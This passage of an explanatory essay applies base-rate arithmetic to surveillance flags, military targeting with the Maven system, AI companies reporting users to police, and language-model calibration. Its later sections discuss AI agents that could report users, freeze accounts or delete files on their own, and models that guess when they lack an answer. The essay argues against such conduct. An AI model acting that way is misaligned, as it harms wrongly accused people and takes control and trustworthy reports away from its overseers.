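In Xinjiang, a region of western China where most Uyghurs live, the police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officers used with the platform, and found that the app treated using an unusual amount of electricity and avoiding one's neighbours, among other behaviours, as suspicious.

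According to one of the leaked police bulletins, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to the internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational centres, and its embassy in London called the documents fabricated.

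Officials thus detained about two-thirds of the people on the list within days. That fraction measures how the police acted on the flags, so it cannot serve as a PPV. The documents mention no trial or independent inquiry that could have shown officials that someone was wrongly flagged. Another bulletin told officials to send people to the camps if they could not rule out suspicion. Under such a rule, missing evidence counts against the person flagged, and vague flags are the most dangerous because they are the hardest to disprove.

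The base rate alone shows the error. If even half of those 24,412 people had been terrorists, the police would have found more than 12,000 in one week in part of one region.

### Deterrence, leads and attacks that nobody can count

Defenders of these programmes have three replies to results like these. One is that the programmes deter attacks. Crowder told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that what protects aircraft is "the terrorists not knowing which flight we are on". He may be right, but unpredictability is a reason to assign marshals to flights at random rather than by a secret rule, because an attacker who worked out the rule could avoid the flights it selected.

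Agencies also say that their flags are only leads. Asked about Gabbard, TSA told Taibbi that matching a rule "does not constitute derogatory information about an individual". This argument is good for European booking records, where leads go first to a reviewer at a desk. It is weaker for Quiet Skies, because TSA's software put people who matched the rules in its "high risk" category although, as GAO noted, nobody had determined that they were high risk. Some leads also take so much effort to follow that they crowd out better ones. Taibbi testified that three marshals followed Gabbard on each flight, and those marshals could not follow anyone else at the same time.

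The remaining reply, that nobody can count the attacks that did not happen, is partly true. If there would have been one attack on an American flight every five years on average without Quiet Skies, there would still be about a 25% chance of seven years without one, so the lack of attacks is poor evidence that the programme worked. There may also have been no attacker to stop, so Noem's point that the programme never stopped an attack is poor evidence that it failed.

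A few successes would also have been enough to justify the programme's budget. If the government values a life at $10 million, a programme that spends $200 million a year needs to save 20 lives a year to be worthwhile. Preventing the loss of one airliner with 200 people aboard every ten years would achieve that.

When a flag prevents an attack, it leaves evidence that deterrence does not, such as a weapon found, an arrest or a passenger refused boarding. Quiet Skies produced almost no such evidence. Any benefit from the air marshals would also have to be additional to that of the checkpoint, because the passengers they followed should already have been through an enhanced search. The inspector general's audit, as quoted by Techdirt, found that the marshals could not show that following these passengers was the best use of their time.

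### What random audits would show

An agency can replace much of this argument with measurement by investigating random samples of both the people it flagged and the people it did not. The flagged sample gives the PPV. It has to be random because officials tend to pursue the strongest flags first, and the hit rate among those cases would overstate the rate among the rest.

The unflagged sample shows how many targets the system misses. Suppose software flags 1 car in 100 near a border. Officers search 1,000 flagged cars and find drugs in 50, then search 1,000 unflagged cars and find drugs in 5. The PPV is 5%, and a flagged car is about nine times as likely to carry drugs as a random one. But among a million cars, searching every flagged car would catch about 500 smugglers and miss about 4,950, so the sensitivity is only 9%. This estimate is rough because it depends on the five unflagged cars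 found with drugs. The 95% interval for that count gives a sensitivity of between about 4% and 24%.

Searching the unflagged cars would intrude on nearly 1,000 innocent drivers, and in many places it would be illegal without their consent. An agency can avoid this if it already makes random checks for other reasons. TSA's software, for example, picks some passengers at random for the same enhanced search that Quiet Skies passengers received. TSA officials told GAO that they would have to work out which comparison group made sense before using search results to judge the rules. The randomly selected passengers were an obvious choice. If searches had found weapons or explosives no more often among flagged passengers than among random ones, the rules would have added nothing at the checkpoint.

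Random checks of unflagged people cannot measure how many targets a system misses when the targets are extremely rare. If investigators in the imaginary country of 55 million looked into 10,000 unflagged people and found no couriers, then by the rule of three there could still be up to 16,500 missed couriers, which is 30 times as many as there are. Agencies that look for terrorists instead have to check whether the system had already flagged the ones they catch by other means. None of the seven suspects from the Hamburg cell fitted the German profile. If they were typical, the profile probably covered no more than about 35% of such people.

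A lottery can also test whether the action taken after a flag works. Marshals could not cover every flight that carried a Quiet Skies passenger. If TSA had randomly chosen which of these flights to cover, it could have compared the flights with and without marshals for security incidents, though not for anything as rare as a hijacking.

The people who run the programme should not run the audit, and the auditors should decide in advance what counts as a correct flag. The audited files have to include people whom reviewers cleared as well as those they referred for further action. The 2022 judgment already requires European passenger units to document every human review, so an auditor there could start by rechecking a random sample of a few hundred cleared matches.

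## AI systems that recommend or take irreversible action

Most of the systems described so far produce a score or match people against a rule. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write, can also read messages and informants' reports and write the case against a person. If it has access to other software, it can act on its own conclusion. Real targets are equally rare whichever system is used, so a flag from a language model needs the same likelihood ratio as any other flag.

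### What better reading can find

Using more kinds of records can make a flag more reliable. SKYNET used only phone metadata, in which a reporter may look just like a courier. A model that also used the reporter's published articles might tell the two apart.

No model can find a difference that the records do not contain. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains this limit for programs that try to detect whether a person or an AI wrote an essay. For every possible essay, there is a probability that a person would write it and a probability that an AI would. Adding up the smaller of the two across all essays gives the overlap between the two kinds of writing. If people and AI each write half of the essays, even the best possible detector misjudges a share of them equal to half the overlap, so an overlap of 10% means that it misjudges 5% of the essays. If couriers and reporters leave identical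 phone records, the overlap is complete, and even the best model can only guess which is which.

Text detectors can also flag writing that only resembles what they are looking for. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that people had written in English as a second language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. The rate fell to 12% after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, apparently because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. Those detectors are old, but a model that reads private messages for signs of violence could similarly misread slang, dialect or dark humour.

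Schnell notes that a detector has only the finished text to work from and cannot get more information from its author. An AI agent can look for new evidence, for example by checking whether a flagged phone belongs to a news organisation. This may be the most useful thing a language model can add, because such checks require few resources and do no lasting harm.

### Base rates, stated probabilities and "I don't know"

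Language models seem to be better at updating on evidence than at choosing a starting assumption. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had models predict the flips of biased coins. As the models saw more flips, they broadly followed Bayes' theorem, and most of their errors came from a poor starting assumption. The flips also influenced their predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. Someone judging a single person has no long run of observations to correct a poor starting assumption, and when targets are rare, that assumption strongly affects the conclusion.

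A model that isn't given a base rate may predict a rare event far too often. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) asked a small reasoning model to read hospital notes and predict whether a patient would have a cardiac arrest, which happens in 1% to 4% of adult hospital stays. The simplified prompt they print asks for evidence on both sides but gives no base rate. They write that in tasks like this the model's conclusions are typically right about half the time. Predicting "no" for every patient would be right at least 96% of the time. If half of the model's conclusions about cardiac arrest were wrong, it must have raised false alarms for at least 46% of patients, unless many of its answers were "not sure".

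They then trained a simple statistical model to recognise and reverse the language model's mistakes, and reported a much better PPV. This method needs many cases with known outcomes, which agencies looking for couriers lack.

Their savings formula gives the PPV above which a preventive step is worth taking when the step sometimes fails. If a step costs a fraction *k* of what the harm would cost, and works with probability *e*, it pays for itself only when the PPV is above *k* ÷ *e*. For example, an extra nurse visit that costs 1% as much as the harm and works half the time is worth making at any PPV above 2%.

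Developers can train models to state better probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded a model both for correct answers and for a good Brier score on its stated confidence. This improved calibration without making the answers less accurate. But the Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and a model says 1 in 100, the average extra penalty is the square of the difference, about 0.0001. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, about a hundred times as much. A model could therefore score very well while overstating the danger from ordinary people a hundredfold.

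Some questions can't be answered, and the right response is to say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions that included unanswerable ones, such as those based on a false premise or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training models to reason step by step made them worse at it by 24% on average. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures may not describe current ones.

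More recent tests show large differences between leading models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). If a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions, guessing on 59% of the rest would make 28% of its answers wrong, compared with less than 3% if it guessed on 4%.

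These questions have factual answers that someone can look up, but whether a stranger will attack someone may not be written down anywhere, so the figures cannot show how often a model would wrongly accuse someone. They do show that an overseer cannot assume a capable model will indicate when it lacks an answer.

Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct answer earns one. The threshold for taking an action is also 90% when the harm from acting wrongly is nine times the benefit from acting correctly.

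### One journey presented as five reasons

A written case carries a risk that a score alone does not. Suppose a man's phone leaves home one evening, stays overnight in a border town and returns the next day. If 1 person in 10,000 belongs to an armed group, and members make such trips five times as often as other people, the trip raises the chance that he is a member from 0.01% to 0.05%.

A language model might explain the flag by writing that he travelled to a border area, stayed overnight, broke with his usual routine, came near unfamiliar phones and missed his normal evening calls. All five statements would be true, but they would describe one trip, and a man who went there for a wedding would match them all. A reader who treated them as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would multiply the odds by 3,125 and put the probability at 24%, which is nearly 500 times too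 high.

People also make this mistake without AI. Baker (2026) recounts in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* how NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three journalists. The CIA had the street address of a Yugoslav supply agency but no coordinates, so analysts worked out its position from three outdated maps. They picked a building 300 metres away that the embassy had recently moved into. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database did not include it. Each review relied on the one before, so one mistake looked like several confirmations in the file.

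Language models make such files much easier to produce. One model can summarise a record, another can assess the summary and a third can approve the assessment, all without anyone looking at new evidence. A reviewer can test for this by removing the trip from the records and having the model write the case again. If all five reasons disappear, they count as one reason because they all depended on the trip.

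### The war on Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven, a targeting platform made by the American data company Palantir, puts satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen, identifies objects and ranks ways to strike them. Baker, who worked from public demonstrations and manuals, writes that Maven's language model only helps analysts search and summarise reports.

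On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016.

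The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. The UN mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit it in a US airstrike, and American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in March President Trump blamed Iran, as The Intercept (2026) reported.

The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November and most accounts rely on unnamed sources. Analysts noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Some officers expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data, while Palantir said that finding flaws in the data was not its responsibility. Three sources told CNN that the targeting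 platform did contain alerts, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The sources also disagree about the role of AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that human analysts had failed to notice the change and that the compound had probably been on a target list long before the war. Bloomberg's later investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, found that Maven had recommended the site for the first day and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much.

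Both accounts could be true. People may have mislabeled the building years earlier, and Maven may then have passed the label on to officers who assumed someone had checked it. The outdated record is the best-supported cause. It is still unknown whether those officers would have caught the mistake without Maven.

The UN mission went further and concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the building, rejecting the possibility that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had hit it by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Intentional targeting is compatible with the outdated record, because officers can deliberately hit a building they wrongly believe to be military.

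### Why Minab was not a false flag on a rare target

When a system wrongly flags a reporter as a courier, its data about his travels may be accurate. The mistake is in the inference, and such mistakes are common because couriers are so rare. In Minab, military buildings were not rare on that block, and the site's classification had once been correct. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the record was not updated after the site changed.

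A system's positive predictive value (PPV) can be excellent when its list is built but much worse by the time someone uses the list. Suppose a list contains 1,000 military buildings, and each has a 1% chance per year of passing into civilian use. About 10 of the buildings will be civilian one year after the last check, and about 96 after ten years. A confidence score that ignores the age of the data will be the same in both cases.

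More accurate image recognition would not necessarily help. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures measure object identification, such as telling a truck from a tank. In Minab, the building was at its recorded location, but the officers needed to know who was using it.

A fresh check would probably have shown that the building was a school. Albergotti notes that newer satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that an ordinary internet search could have found the school. Waiting for the check would have carried little risk of losing the target because a building cannot move. Even if the harm of hitting a full school only equaled the benefit of hitting a real base, a 1% chance of losing the target by waiting would have justified striking at once only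 if the building was at least 99% likely to be a base.

### Reporting users to the police

AI companies face the rare-target problem when they decide which users to report to the police. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)). OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that staff had reviewed and banned the account. They did not tell the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

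The complaint against OpenAI was therefore about a missed warning rather than a false alarm. The law firm Edelson, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some had wanted to contact the police. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

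O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, after starting to refine them with outside experts "several months ago". A case can now qualify even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and the company would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, still uses the test of an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, so the evidence needed to meet the threshold has changed more than its wording.

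To see what such a change does, imagine a service with a billion users, of whom 1 in a million, or 1,000 people, will commit serious violence within a year. Suppose the software flags half of them and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, giving 500 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. The company could then apply one of three rules.

| Rule for telling the police | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | PPV |
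|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers require a stated target, method and time | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Reviewers also accept less explicit signs | 400 | 4,000 | 9% |
| The company reports every flag | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

These figures are invented, but any company that relaxes its rule faces this kind of choice. Under the second rule, the company reports 300 more dangerous people and 3,900 more harmless ones than under the first, or 13 harmless people for each dangerous one. If the police can stop only a quarter of the attackers they hear about, that becomes 52 harmless people for each attack prevented. That may be acceptable if an officer visits for a calm conversation, but not if armed police break down the door. Moving to the third rule adds 960 harmless people for each dangerous one and would probably make the useful reports too hard to find.

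The best rule for reporting accounts to the police depends partly on how many other accounts looked as alarming as the shooter's in June 2025, so it cannot be determined from one missed attack. Reporting them all might have been well worth it if there were 20, but if there were 20,000, it would have sent police to thousands of people who were writing crime fiction or venting anger. OpenAI could count them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for reports to the police about violence. The two kinds of report differ because an abusive image is evidence of a crime that has already happened, while a report about future violence is usually a forecast.

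The ban in June 2025 was a mild action, but it may have left OpenAI with less information about the shooter. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her. A company that bans someone it considers dangerous should therefore plan how it will notice if that person returns.

### When the AI system itself can act

An AI agent with access to email could report a user, freeze an account or delete files without waiting for anyone. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models, says that Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. Safety here includes not undermining appropriate human oversight.

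Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. In long tasks, Claude should take special care before a destructive step, since pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then. Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic does not think Claude's judgment is good enough.

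The reasons it gives fit the arithmetic of rare targets. Claude often cannot verify what people tell it or see the wider situation, and someone may be trying to deceive it. All copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. If a model had a billion conversations a day and wrongly decided to call the police in 1 of every 10 million, it would make 100 false calls a day. Having a second copy check each decision might prevent few of them, because both copies would tend to misread the same innocent people.

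Such caution will sometimes leave a real danger unaddressed, and Anthropic accepts this. The constitution contains no numerical threshold, and training a model on it does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Specialised models may also have different rules. An operator who gives an agent the power to take irreversible actions should therefore limit that power in the software as well, for example by requiring a person's approval before each one.

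### What a recommendation should state

A recommendation to detain or kill someone should include the figures that the decision depends on, whether a person or a model writes it. The example below is for a phone flagged as belonging to a courier in the imaginary country of 55 million people.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | The user carries messages for the group now |
| The base rate used | 1 in 100,000 residents |
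| The PPV, with an interval | 16 of 200 randomly chosen past flags were right: 8%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 13% |
| Which evidence is shared | All four travel indicators come from one phone's location records; one informant's report is separate |
| The age of the evidence | Someone last confirmed the phone's owner five months ago |
| The cost of waiting | About 5% of such people disappear within a week |
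| The reversible alternative | Confirm who has the phone, then question him |

An official can use these entries to calculate the minimum probability that justifies acting before a check. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct action does good, and 5% of targets escape during a check, that minimum is about 95%. If the benefit is ten times the harm, it is about 67%. The PPV is only 8%, so the official should choose the reversible alternative. The informant's report may raise the 8%, but only by as much as the agency's records on that informant justify.

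A language model can help fill in the form, but it should not invent the numbers. Each figure needs a link to the records behind it, because a model can generate a convincing interval without any data to support it. If the agency has no records of past flags, the PPV entry should be "unknown", and officials should not treat the flag as grounds for irreversible action.

The main objection is that meeting these demands takes time, and delay gets people killed. A missile crew preparing to fire will not wait while an analyst traces four indicators to their source. Acting quickly can also protect a country's own soldiers and shorten a war. The objection holds in some cases, which the entry for the harm from waiting takes into account.

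An agency can fill in much of the form before an attack because the base rate, the PPV and the escape rate describe the system. For fixed buildings, analysts can do nearly all the work before a war begins. At ten minutes each, checking the current use of 1,000 buildings would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Even if the checks had only kept the Minab school off the target list, they would have saved more than 150 lives.

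The evidence that faster targeting saves lives is also thin. Baker describes the American exercises that developed Maven, in which 20 soldiers handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each soldier. The 2003 targeting was the fastest the United States had managed until then. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's search for senior Iraqi leaders, recommended 50 strikes, none of which killed the intended person. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the US Air Force found that British officers in the same campaign worked more slowly and cautiously, and that the shifts they led had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. The British also had stricter rules, so their pace may not have been the reason. Baker does not report how many real targets they let go.

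Armies could settle the question by investigating what their strikes hit. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used sensors to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh trail and made its own estimates of how many it destroyed. The CIA found that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a single year than were believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that an army that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon has lost many of the people who did that work, and former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of its civilian-harm mission was gone.
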